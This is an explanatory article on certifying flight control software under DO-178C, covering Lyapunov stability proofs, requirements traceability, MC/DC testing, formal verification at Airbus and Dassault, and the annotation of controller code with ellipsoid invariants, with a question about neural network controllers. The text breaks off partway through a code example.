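# Certifying flight control software from specification to binary, and whether the method can hold a neural network controller to its proofs

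## Flight control programs, stability and the steps from design to machine code

Flight control software turns the pilot's commands and measurements of the aircraft's motion into movements of the control surfaces, or into motor speeds on a multirotor drone. Aviation authorities approve it based on evidence, organised under the guidance document DO-178C, that links each requirement to the source code and to the machine code on board. Control researchers have added a mathematical proof that the aircraft returns to its intended state after a disturbance, and they carry this proof from the design equations into the source code. Some small aircraft now fly under neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set by training rather than chosen individually by engineers. It is an open question how far the same method can prove that such a controller behaves as intended.

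### One cycle of the program

NASA built an early digital flight control system by replacing the mechanical controls of an F-8C jet with a computer from the Apollo moon programme and an analog backup. Deets's *Design and Development Experience with a Digital Fly-by-Wire Control System* describes the cycle. Sensors measured the positions of the stick and rudder pedals, and an inertial measurement unit measured the aircraft's attitude. The program estimated rotation rates from the attitude, then used formulas called control laws to calculate a command for each control surface. If a command differed implausibly from the previous one, the program switched to a simpler law for that axis. Converters turned the command into an electrical signal with 384 levels on either side of zero, and hydraulic actuators moved the surface. The main cycle repeated every 30 milliseconds.

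Later programs have the same shape. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes a family of C control programs, up to 132,000 lines long, that initialise their state variables and then repeat one cycle forever: read the inputs, compute the outputs and the new state, write the outputs, and wait for the next clock tick. Engineers draw most of this code as block diagrams, which a generator translates into C. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software (extended version)* (2014) notes that the outer loop in generated code runs without end, but every loop inside it has a fixed upper limit on its repetitions. Each cycle is therefore finite, and an analyst can compare its longest running time with the interval between ticks.

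The faster a vehicle moves, the shorter that interval must be. For the Space Shuttle's autopilot, engineers first proposed 50 to 100 cycles per second. According to NASA, the load on the computer reduced the rate to 25, with a limit of 20 milliseconds on the delay between input and output. An insect-sized robot needs a much higher rate. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025), a neural network controller ran 1,000 times per second. Flight accuracy changed moderately at rates above 200 and became clearly worse at 50.

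### Plant, closed loop and stability

Control engineers use the word plant for the physical system under control, or for the equations that stand for it. Its state x is the list of numbers that fixes what happens next, such as angles and rotation rates. If u is the command, the plant takes x to a next state x⁺ = f(x, u). A controller is a rule π that picks the command from the state, u = π(x). Put together, the two form the closed loop, in which each acts on the other at every time step:

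x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

An example with a single number as its state shows the main points about stability. The plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + u, so without control any deviation from zero grows by 10% per step. The controller commands u = −0.3x, and the actuator limits u to between −1 and 1. For small deviations the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.8x, and the state shrinks towards the target, zero. Above x = 3.33 the actuator is at its limit and the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x − 1. The state still shrinks if x is below 10, but it stays constant at exactly 10 and grows without bound above 10.

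The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop always returns to its target. In this example, it is every state between −10 and 10. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definition of stability. A target state is stable if, for any distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that every path starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and paths that start close enough converge to it.

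Nobody can check "forever" by simulation. The usual way round this is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which plays the part of an energy. It is a continuous function V of the state that meets two conditions:

- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else;
- V(x⁺) is smaller than V(x) for every state x other than the target.

Both conditions concern a single step, and stability over unlimited time follows from them. Bof and colleagues prove by contradiction that V cannot keep falling by ever smaller amounts and level off above zero. Suppose V levelled off at some c > 0. The states would then remain in a closed shell that excludes the target, and on such a shell the decrease per step has a positive minimum γ. Once V came within γ of c, the next step would take it below c, contradicting the assumption.

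Many proofs further require that V shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ, the decrease margin, at each step, so that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). In the toy example, V = x² works. Where the actuator is not at its limit, V falls to 0.64 of its value at each step, so κ is 0.36. If the proof must cover all states up to 5, the worst case is x = 5, which moves to 4.5, and κ drops to 0.19. For states up to 9, it is about 0.02. Enlarging the proved region therefore reduces the margin, which later has to absorb numerical error.

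The guarantee for all time comes from level sets, the sets of states where V is below some value ρ. If V falls at every step, a state that starts in such a set stays in it. But a computer can check the conditions only over a bounded region, typically a box of states, and a system that moves in discrete steps may jump out of the box to states where the conditions have not been checked. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a tool that can check such conditions for neural network controllers, therefore adds the requirement that for every state in the box with V below ρ, the next state must also lie in the box. If x is in the box and V(x) < ρ, the next state is then in the box too, and V there is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is also below ρ. The next state therefore belongs to the same set, and the same argument applies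 at every later step. The set lies wholly inside the region of attraction, though it may be much smaller.

Feron and Alegre (2008), in *Control software analysis, Part II*, work through a case closer to practice. Their plant is a mechanical system with a position and a velocity, sampled every hundredth of a second. The controller clips the measured position to the range from −1 to 1 and stores two numbers between steps, so the state of the closed loop has four components. Their V is quadratic, xᵀPx with a four-by-four matrix P, the usual choice for linear systems, and its level set is an ellipsoid. If the controller's memory starts at zero and the mechanical system starts at rest within about 3.1 units of the target, the state never leaves the ellipsoid.

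### A neural network as a controller

A feedforward neural network is a formula built in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple function to each one. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In symbols, the first layer's input is z⁰ = x, each hidden layer computes zᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(Wᵏ⁺¹zᵏ + bᵏ⁺¹), and the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. The function the whole network computes consists of flat pieces joined along creases.

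The toy controller is already one of these. The command −0.3x with limits at −1 and 1 equals

1 − ReLU(0.3x + 1) + ReLU(0.3x − 1),

a network with two hidden units. In form, then, a trained controller differs little from a conventional one with limits on its signals. The differences lie in the number of pieces and in where the weights come from.

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, used a network of a more realistic size to fly a 1.2 kg quadrotor. PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot. Their network takes 15 numbers describing the drone's state, passes them through hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and returns four motor commands. It has 3,136 weights, not counting the added constants. It replaced the autopilot's cascade of controllers, from position control down to the allocation of thrust among the motors. Reinforcement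 learning had set the weights by trial and error in a simulator, using a score that rewarded accurate tracking and smooth commands. A script then converted the trained network to a C array, which the team compiled together with the autopilot.

The array holds nearly everything in the program that is specific to this drone's controller. The code that evaluates the network is a generic routine of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. One evaluation took 93.4 microseconds, and a new cycle started roughly every 1,540 microseconds. At the speed Deets gives for the F-8's computer, the multiplications alone would have taken about 0.15 seconds, or five of the F-8's cycles. The evidence that the controller worked came from simulation and from a flight round a square course in a motion-capture room, with the conventional controllers handling take-off and landing. This is good evidence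 about that flight, but it does not establish a region of attraction.

### Numbers in the computer

The definitions above assume real numbers of unlimited precision, but a processor stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds whatever does not fit.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores a number as an integer times a constant step. The F-8's computer worked this way, with 14 binary digits and a sign. The rounding error is at most one step for any number that fits the format, and larger numbers overflow. Small errors can still add up. The Patriot air defence system counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), GAO's official investigation of a Patriot failure in the Gulf War, traced the fault to a conversion of that count limited to 24 binary digits. The error was less than a ten-millionth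 of a second per tick, but after 100 hours of continuous running it had reached 0.3433 seconds, which shifted the radar's search area by 687 metres. The battery did not engage an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers.

Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as a limited set of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, call it the most common way of approximating real numbers. It covers a huge range, but the rounding error grows with the size of the number. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, while those around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of the terms can thus change the result of a sum, including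 the sum of dozens of products that each unit in a network layer computes.

Feron and Alegre say openly that their stability proof treats computation on real numbers as exact, and that this assumption is false.

### From requirements to processor

Between the wish for a stable aircraft and the electrical signals that move its surfaces stand five artefacts, each made from the one before.

| Artefact | Conventional controller | Trained network |
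|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the aircraft must do, for instance settle at the commanded attitude | The same |
| Model | Equations or a block diagram of plant and controller | Equations or a simulator of the plant, and a file of weights |
| Source code | C code from a generator or a programmer | An array of weights in C and a routine that evaluates it |
| Object code | Machine instructions from a compiler, linked into one binary | The same, with the weights stored as data |
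| Processor | The chip that runs the binary, with finite numbers and a deadline in each cycle | The same |

A stability proof normally concerns the model and takes a control engineer to write, while the people who check programs work on the code. In *From Design to Implementation*, Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2013) describe a semantic gap between the two groups and set out to bridge it with a code generator that carries the proof from the model into the code.

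Even a careful translation can introduce errors that are easy to miss. Feron and Alegre print their controller as equations, as a short MATLAB program, and as a sketch in C. The MATLAB line correctly clips the measurement y to the range from −1 to 1, but the C line, as printed, clips only at the lower end, so it returns 5 when y is 5. The stability argument still holds, because inside the ellipsoid it requires only that the clipped value lie between 0.2y and y, and y itself meets that condition. But the C program does not do what the equations prescribe, and a stability proof alone would not have revealed the error.

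The other steps carry different risks. Source code replaces the real numbers in the equations with finite-precision ones. A compiler may reorder a sum or contain a bug. On the chip, a cycle can overrun its deadline or a memory cell can fail. The F-8's computer had circuits to detect corrupted memory words and programs stuck in a loop, neither of which appears in the closed-loop equations. A proof about the model applies to the aircraft only if every later step preserves its conclusion, either exactly or within an error that the decrease margin can absorb.

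## How DO-178C links requirements, code and tests

DO-178C lets developers choose their own methods if they can show that the software meets a list of objectives. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it in December 2011 to replace DO-178B, from 1992. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which makes programming tools, describes it as the primary document by which American, European and Canadian authorities approve software for commercial aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* explains that it also contains activities that can satisfy the objectives and descriptions of the evidence developers should produce.

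### How severity sets the level

Safety engineers first work out what a failure of each function would do to the aircraft. They follow a separate guideline for whole aircraft and systems, ARP4754B, under which, according to TASKING's *DO-178C Certification*, the hazard analyses must be complete before system development starts. The worst effect that an error in a piece of software could have sets its level, from A, where an error can cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those need independence. Independence means, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains, that someone who did not produce an item verifies it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the counts:

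| Level | Failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Going from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, including testing the code against its detailed requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests run. Going from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives but increases the number that need an independent checker by 12.

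Rapita Systems also lists a failure rate for each level. For level A it is at most one in a billion, which aviation engineers count per flight hour and apply to the whole system, including hardware. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test campaign could confirm that rate for a new program. The objectives therefore concern how people build and check the software. In the 2009 paper *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera say the main reason for this emphasis is that classical verification methods cannot prove that a program is free of errors.

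### One requirement, from the aircraft to the code

An invented example shows how the links work. Suppose that the elevator of a business jet, the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, can move 25 degrees either way, but that at high speed more than 10 degrees could break the tail. The software that enforces the limit is then level A. Its engineers write this chain of requirements:

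| Requirement | Text | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-12 (system) | In flight above 250 knots, the elevator shall move no more than 10° from neutral. Otherwise it may move up to 25°. | Hazard analysis |
| HLR-31 (high-level) | The software shall limit the elevator command to ±10° when the aircraft is airborne and faster than 250 knots, and to ±25° otherwise, except as HLR-32 provides. | SYS-12 |
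| HLR-32 (high-level, derived) | When the aircraft is airborne and the airspeed signal is invalid, the software shall apply the ±10° limit. | Nothing |
| LLR-70 (low-level) | Set *lim* to 10 if *airborne* is true and either *speed* is above 250 or *invalid* is true. Otherwise set *lim* to 25. | HLR-31, HLR-32 |
| LLR-71 (low-level) | Return *cmd* if it lies between −*lim* and *lim*, return *lim* if it is greater, and return −*lim* if it is less than −*lim*. | HLR-31, HLR-32 |

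The high-level requirements describe what the software does at its boundary with the rest of the system. The low-level ones are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly:

```c
float limit_elevator(float cmd, float speed, bool airborne, bool invalid)
{
    float lim = 25.0f;                            /* LLR-70 */
    if (airborne && (speed > 250.0f || invalid))  /* LLR-70 */
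        lim = 10.0f;                              /* LLR-70 */
    if (cmd > lim)  return lim;                   /* LLR-71 */
    if (cmd < -lim) return -lim;                  /* LLR-71 */
    return cmd;                                   /* LLR-71 */
}
```

In C, the sign && means "and" and || means "or".

HLR-32 is a derived requirement, one that the software engineers added and that does not follow from any requirement above it. They added it because SYS-12 does not cover a broken airspeed sensor, but the program has to do something when the sensor breaks. HLR-32 then allows the pilot only 10 of the 25 degrees, which protects the tail but may be too little to raise the nose before touchdown. Programmers cannot judge that risk alone, so they must pass derived requirements back to the safety engineers. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper by Brown,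 Delseny and colleagues on the drafting of the rules for proofs, points out that only a review, not a proof, can establish that a derived requirement is correct and has a reason to exist.

Traceability means that the developers record these links in both directions. They can follow the links down from SYS-12 to find any requirement that nobody has implemented, and up from the code to find any line that nobody asked for. LLR-70 serves two high-level requirements, so the links do not form a simple tree. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), the head of a company that verifies aircraft software says his staff give each link an identifier, a version and a review status. Where the connection is not obvious, they also attach a written explanation, because auditors kept asking for one. If the safety engineers lower the speed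 in SYS-12 to 240 knots, the developers can follow the links to find the requirements, lines of code and tests that they need to recheck.

### Tests that come from the requirements

Testers must derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. For example, Feron and Alegre printed a line of C that clips a measurement only from below. A tool that generated tests from that line would record 5 as the right output for an input of 5, and the code would pass. A tester working from the equations would expect 1 and find the error. Romanski told Electronic Design that vendors sell such generators and that relying on them violates DO-178C.

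Normal-range tests for the limiter would include commands of 7 and 20 degrees, and speeds just below and just above 250 knots. Robustness tests add abnormal inputs, such as a command of 1,000 degrees. Another abnormal input is NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value that results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN command passes both checks in the function above and continues towards the actuator. The code does not violate LLR-71. The fault is in the requirement, which covers commands inside, above and below the limits but not NaN.

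### When the testers may stop

Testers use coverage analysis to decide when they have tested enough. They first check that every requirement has tests. Then they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also exercise both the true and false outcomes of every decision, such as the condition of an "if".

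Level A demands modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision may combine several simple conditions, and the decision about the elevator limit combines three. Under MC/DC each condition must take both values, and for each one the tests must show that it can change the outcome of the decision by itself. Four tests do this for the limiter, all with a command of 20 degrees:

| Test | Airborne | Above 250 knots | Airspeed invalid | Narrow limit applies | Expected output |
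|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | 10° |
| 2 | true | false | false | false | 20° |
| 3 | true | false | true | true | 10° |
| 4 | false | false | true | false | 20° |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the speed, tests 2 and 3 only in the validity of the signal, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the aircraft is airborne. In each pair the outcome changes. For level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough for this decision, but code that checked only the speed would pass both. Test 3 catches code that ignores a broken sensor, and test 4 catches code that ignores whether the aircraft is on the ground. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. For ten conditions it would take 1,024, while MC/DC typically needs 11.

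All four tests use a positive command, so the line that returns −*lim* never runs and appears as a gap in the coverage report. Brown and colleagues list the possible explanations for such a gap: a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code (which cannot run), or deactivated code (which this configuration does not use). Here a fifth test with a command of −20 degrees closes the gap.

The five tests now achieve full MC/DC, but none involves NaN. If the programmer had typed 260 instead of 250, tests at 200 and 300 knots would not have revealed the mistake. Coverage measures which code the tests reached, but the quality of the tests still depends on the people who chose the values.

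Companies also count coverage differently. Romanski's staff count only tests of low-level requirements, and for level A they measure coverage in the machine code, which includes instructions added by the compiler. Other companies count tests of high-level requirements and advertise that starting the system alone may cover half the code. Romanski thinks auditors should reject this practice. He sells a competing service, but his argument is good, because a line that happens to run during start-up has not had its result compared with any low-level requirement.

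### Tying the evidence to one build

These results apply to one particular program, so the developers must also show that the aircraft runs that program. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists two records for this purpose. The Software Configuration Index identifies the exact version of every source file and of the executable code, and gives the instructions for building the executable from the source. The Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index identifies the compiler and the other tools. For the limiter, the entries might include revision 7 of the source file, the compiler version and its options, and the part number and checksum of the finished binary.

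Flipping a single bit can turn a stored limit of 10 degrees into 14 in 32-bit floating-point format. To detect such damage, a technician loading the software can compare its checksum, a number calculated from every byte of the file, with the recorded value and reject the copy if they differ. A cyclic redundancy check, a common type of checksum, detects every single-bit change. A match shows that the bytes are the ones the team tested, but not whether they are correct.

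Rebuilding the program with a different compiler option produces a different binary, so the developers must either repeat the tests or justify relying on the old results. Romanski's company runs even its tests of single functions inside the complete linked program that will fly, so that addresses and shared data are the same in the test as in flight.

DO-178C also introduced rules for parameter data, which are values, such as configuration tables, that developers keep in a file separate from the code. The numbers 10, 25 and 250 could go into such a file, and each would trace to SYS-12. A network's weights could go there too, but none of the 3,136 weights in Hegre and colleagues' quadrotor controller traces to a requirement of its own.

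### Tools and models

DO-330, one of several companion documents that RTCA and EUROCAE published with DO-178C, covers the software tools that developers use. As AdaCore explains, a tool needs qualification, its own approval process, when it automates, reduces or eliminates a step and nobody checks its output. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A generator that writes the limiter's C code could insert an error into level A software, so it belongs to TQL-1, the strictest. A tool that can only fail to detect an error, such as a coverage analyser, belongs to TQL-5. The approval holds for one project only, so a vendor can at most call a product "qualifiable".

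Under these rules, according to Souyris and colleagues, developers qualify a proof-producing tool as a verification tool by running it on representative cases and checking that it gives the expected results. Confidence in a proof that covers all inputs therefore depends on a tool tested only on those cases. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study for NASA, identified obstacles to qualifying such tools and ways round them. According to NASA's description of the project, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a tool that searches the possible behaviours of a model. They also explored having the tool write out its proof for a much smaller program to check, so that only the checker would need qualification. In a parallel project, NASA contractors simulated the qualification of two more tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk.

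DO-331 applies when engineers express requirements or designs as models. A control engineer might draw the limiter in Simulink, a block-diagram program, as a comparison, a switch and a block that clips a signal. The diagram can then replace LLR-70 and LLR-71, and a code generator can turn it into C. AdaCore considers the guidance on claiming credit for simulations the most valuable part of DO-331. A simulation can show that the diagram meets HLR-31 before any code exists, but it can't show that the binary does.

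### What a proof may replace

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, allows developers to use a proof as evidence if the notation has an exact mathematical meaning, the method is sound, and they have justified every assumption. A sound method never reports a property as true when it may be false. Brown and colleagues distinguish three families of methods. Deductive methods derive the property by logical steps, usually with a theorem prover. Model checking explores all possible behaviours of a model and produces a counterexample if the property fails. Abstract interpretation analyses a simplified version of the program that includes everything the real one could do, for instance by calculating with ranges instead of single values.

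An engineer would write a contract for the limiter, with the precondition that *cmd* is not NaN and the postcondition that the result obeys LLR-71. The function has two 32-bit inputs and two yes-or-no inputs, which allow about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Five tests check five of these combinations, while a proof covers every one that meets the precondition.

Structural coverage has no meaning for a proof, because nothing runs. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, an article from AdaCore, Dassault Aviation, Airbus and others, describe the four activities that take its place:

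- Developers prove each requirement completely and justify the assumptions. For the limiter, they must show that no other part of the program ever passes it NaN.
- They check that the requirements specify an output for every input. LLR-71 would fail here, since its three cases leave out NaN.
- They check that each output depends only on the inputs it should. If the limiter also read the position of the flaps, this step would reveal it.
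- They review the code by eye for anything that no requirement explains, including lines that can never run.

The second activity finds gaps in the existing requirements. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every requirement someone forgot to write.

Accounts differ, partly in emphasis, on how much testing remains. Brown and colleagues, writing while the committee was still at work, expected tests to stay mandatory and to remain the primary means of verifying the executable code. AdaCore interprets the published supplement more permissively, saying that proofs may replace every kind of test of that code except those showing that it works with the target computer. Under both accounts, some tests on the real hardware remain. Souyris and colleagues give a practical reason to keep more. Manufacturers usually develop the flight control computer almost from scratch for a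 new aircraft, and large test campaigns on it also find hardware faults. A proof about C code counts only if the developers also show that the compiler preserved the proved property in the object code.

### Proofs at Airbus and Dassault

Moy and Ledinot report that verification can cost a project up to seven times as much as the rest of development. Airbus was looking for savings well before DO-178C appeared. Since 2002 it has used what it calls unit proof to replace some of the unit tests (tests of individual functions) for its most critical programs. The method replaced tests of parts of the software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. DO-178B did not provide for unit proof, so Airbus had to get the authorities to accept it as an alternative method.

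An engineer writes the low-level requirements as logical formulas during design. After a programmer has written the C code, a tool called Caveat extracts the data flow, which the engineer compares with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that each function meets its formulas. When a proof fails, the engineer guides the tool or works out why. Airbus found that the total effort was lower than with unit tests, even including the extra analysis of the compiler's output. The gain came mainly in maintenance, because the proofs can be rerun automatically after a change. However, Moy and Ledinot give no figures for Airbus, so outsiders cannot tell how large the saving was.

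Caveat proves each function separately, using stand-ins for the functions it calls, so it can miss a mistake about what another function does. If the limiter returned degrees and the next function expected radians, each could still be proved correct on its own. Airbus was working on proofs for groups of functions to catch such errors, but still relied on tests for the high-level requirements, which it wrote in ordinary language.

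Dassault Aviation used proofs for a different purpose, to check that assertions about the flight control software of its Falcon business jets hold even when inputs are abnormal. A generator produces this code from diagrams, in units of about 50,000 lines. The diagrams contain a few hundred of these assertions, and about 90% of them only require a value to lie in a certain range. Abstract interpretation proved roughly 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest.

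At Dassault, checking the assertions by hand took about one person-month for every release of the software. Setting up the automatic analysis also took about one person-month, but this only had to be repeated after a major change in the algorithms. The automatic analysis therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one that didn't need a new setup. Dassault had never tested these assertions because it judged such tests costly and inconclusive, so its experience is evidence that proofs can replace tedious human reasoning, while only the Airbus case shows them replacing tests.

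To help other companies follow, NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same realistic two-channel flight guidance system. For each method, they produced the kind of evidence an applicant could submit for DO-178C's verification objectives. The studies are not a complete certification, and unlike the Airbus proofs, they did not need an authority's acceptance.

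### Correct code for an unstable aircraft

Between the release of DO-178B in 1992 and 2013, according to Moy and Ledinot, nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This strong record covers only implementation. In the same article, they note that errors found in service tend to be in the requirements, and Brown and colleagues agree.

The command u = −0.3x stabilises the earlier toy plant, x⁺ = 1.1x + u. Suppose someone types −0.03 into the requirement instead. A programmer implements it faithfully, the tests confirm that an input of 10 gives −0.3, coverage is complete and every trace link is in place. The closed loop is now x⁺ = 1.07x, so any deviation grows by 7% per step. Testing the software against its requirements cannot reveal this, because the plant is not part of the software.

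The elevator limit raises the same problem even without a typing error. Reducing the toy actuator's limit from 1 to 0.4, the same ratio as 25 degrees to 10, shrinks the region of attraction from 10 to 4 on either side of the target. So a limit that protects the tail can make it harder to recover from a large disturbance. The traces from SYS-12 to the code show only that the program applies the limit.

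The usual reply is that the system-level process handles this. Under ARP4754, engineers must validate the requirements, checking that they are correct and complete, before handing them to the programmers. Control engineers analyse stability on the equations, then try the control laws in simulators and in flight. Dassault, for example, tests its integrated software with pilots and real hardware in the loop. Such tests would within seconds expose a gain that is wrong by a factor of ten. DO-178C also has an objective on the accuracy of algorithms, and a stability proof could reasonably count as evidence for it.

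This division of labour is sound, and someone does check stability, but the text of the requirements is the only link between the stability analysis of the equations and the tests of the program. For example, a requirement might set a tolerance of 0.1 degrees on a command. Testers can confirm that the program meets this tolerance, but DO-178C does not require anyone to derive it from the decrease margin of a Lyapunov function.

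## Writing a stability proof into the source code of a conventional controller

In 2010 Éric Feron, an aerospace engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed writing the stability proof into the program as assertions between the lines of code. He told verification researchers in *Applications of control to formal software semantics* (2010) that control engineers already have such proofs, "so let's use them beyond cool research papers, inside software".

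The usual stability proof must be converted before it can be written into code. For a linear controller, which updates its stored numbers x by x⁺ = Ax + By with measurement y, engineers compute the eigenvalues of the matrix A. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, the state decays to zero once the input stops. Feron and Alegre (2008), in *Control software analysis, Part I Open-loop properties*, point out that this test is exact but hard to apply to a program, which is a series of assignments rather than a matrix. The test also doesn't show how large a variable can get. A Lyapunov function V solves both problems, because the states with V ≤ 1 form a set, and one can work out where each line of code moves that set.

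They also considered reconstructing the equations from the code and comparing them with the design. This works well when a generator always produces code with the same structure, but is difficult when the code is less regular.

### Assertions and loops

Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed the notation in the late 1960s. A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition. It is valid if, whenever the precondition holds before the code runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. For example, if i + j = 9 before a program adds 1 to i and subtracts 1 from j, then i + j = 9 afterwards. Two triples can be chained if the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second.

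Proving a property of a loop requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the program enters the loop and that each pass preserves. It therefore holds after any number of passes. Finding a useful invariant is hard, and general-purpose tools often fail. For a control program, the engineer who proved stability already has one, which is that the state lies in a particular level set of V.

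### Following an ellipsoid through the code

For a linear system without input, x⁺ = Ax, and a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, the change over one cycle is

V(x⁺) − V(x) = xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x.

V therefore falls for every nonzero state exactly when AᵀPA − P is negative definite, written AᵀPA − P < 0. The unknown P appears linearly in this inequality, so standard solvers find a solution quickly. Scaling P so that the starting state satisfies xᵀPx ≤ 1 then gives an ellipsoid that the state never leaves.

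Jobredeaux (2015), in *Formal Verification of Control Software*, a doctoral thesis that Feron supervised, works through a system with two variables. With the variables renamed, one cycle of the program is:

```c
old = a;
a = -0.1*a + 0.1*b;
b = -0.3*old - 0.2*b;
```

The solver's matrix gives V = 0.2009a² + 0.0186ab + 0.1904b². The program starts at a = 1 and b = 2, where V is 0.9997. One cycle takes it to a = 0.1 and b = −0.7, where V is 0.094.

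This is only one run, and the proof has to cover every state in the ellipsoid. Each line of the program is a linear map, and there is a simple rule for what such a map does to an ellipsoid. If Q is the inverse of P, and x lies in the ellipsoid that Q describes, then Mx lies in the ellipsoid that MQMᵀ describes. The matrix M can be read off the line of code. Applying the rule line by line gives these ranges:

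| Point in the program | a | b | old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the cycle | ±2.23 | ±2.29 | – |
| After the first line | ±2.23 | ±2.29 | ±2.23 |
| After the second line | ±0.33 | ±2.29 | ±2.23 |
| After the third line | ±0.33 | ±0.79 | no longer needed |

The rule uses Q because of lines like the first one. Once *old* equals *a*, the three variables must lie on a flat disc in three-dimensional space. Q can describe this disc with a width of zero in the direction perpendicular to it, whereas P would have to be infinite in that direction.

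The last proof obligation, at the end of the loop, is to show that the final ellipsoid, Q′, lies inside the first, Q. This holds if Q − Q′ has no negative eigenvalue, and here Q′ fits by a wide margin. Only this check distinguishes a stable controller from an unstable one, because all the earlier steps would succeed for either.

As with the clipping error described earlier, the check can miss code that departs from the equations. If the programmer had written *a* instead of *old* in the third line, the program would behave differently but would still pass the check, because the faulty version is also stable and its final ellipsoid also fits inside the first.

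### Adding a measurement

Feron's main example is the clipping controller described earlier, whose plant is a mass on a spring. With y for the measurement, clipped to ±1, its two stored numbers change as follows:

x₁⁺ = 0.499x₁ − 0.05x₂ + y

x₂⁺ = 0.01x₁ + x₂

V can now rise, because the measurement keeps pushing the state around. The proof shows instead that the state stays in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 whatever the measurements are. It uses a technique called the S-procedure, which looks for a matrix P and a number μ between 0 and 1 such that, for every x and y,

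V(x⁺) ≤ μV(x) + (1 − μ)y².

If V(x) and y² are both at most 1, the right-hand side is at most μ + (1 − μ) = 1, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. In the annotated program, this step comes between two lines of code and executes nothing. It combines an ellipsoid for the state and a range for the measurement into a single larger ellipsoid, which the next assignment transforms as before.

Such proofs are easy to get wrong by hand. Feron and Alegre print a matrix P with μ = 0.01 and conclude that neither stored number exceeds 7. But if y stays at 1, x₂ keeps rising until x₁ falls to zero, at x₂ = 20, so the printed ellipsoid is not invariant. For the same two-state controller, Wang and colleagues later used a different matrix with μ = 0.9991, which does satisfy the inequality and allows x₂ to reach 20.15. The inequality holds only narrowly, with the ellipsoid's extent in the x₂ direction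 shrinking by 0.00004 over one cycle.

These assertions also cover only the controller, fed with arbitrary measurements, and not the mass on the spring. Engineers call this property open-loop stability. It does not guarantee that the controller will steady the mass, as an apparent mistake in the 2008 paper shows. In the annotated listings, the coefficients that compute the command have the opposite signs from those in the original program, so the controller would amplify the motion it should damp. The assertions about the stored numbers still hold, because the command affects those numbers only through the mass. In the second part of their work, Feron and Alegre therefore represent the plant as another program that runs alongside the controller, so that the assertions can cover both.

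### From a Simulink diagram to checked C

Annotating even a short program like this by hand is laborious, so groups at Georgia Tech and Onera, with partners elsewhere, automated the work. In their method, which they called credible autocoding, the generator produces the code together with a proof that another tool can check.

In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the engineer draws the controller in Simulink and connects its stored signals to a special block that holds P and μ. A second block of the same kind states the assumed range of the input. The groups extended Gene-Auto, an open-source generator that translates Simulink diagrams into C, so that it turns these blocks into comments in ACSL, a specification language for C programs. Compilers ignore the comments. The generator places the ellipsoid at the beginning and end of the function that runs one cycle, computes the intermediate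 ellipsoids, and attaches a contract to each assignment. For the second line of the small program above, the contract would look like this:

```c
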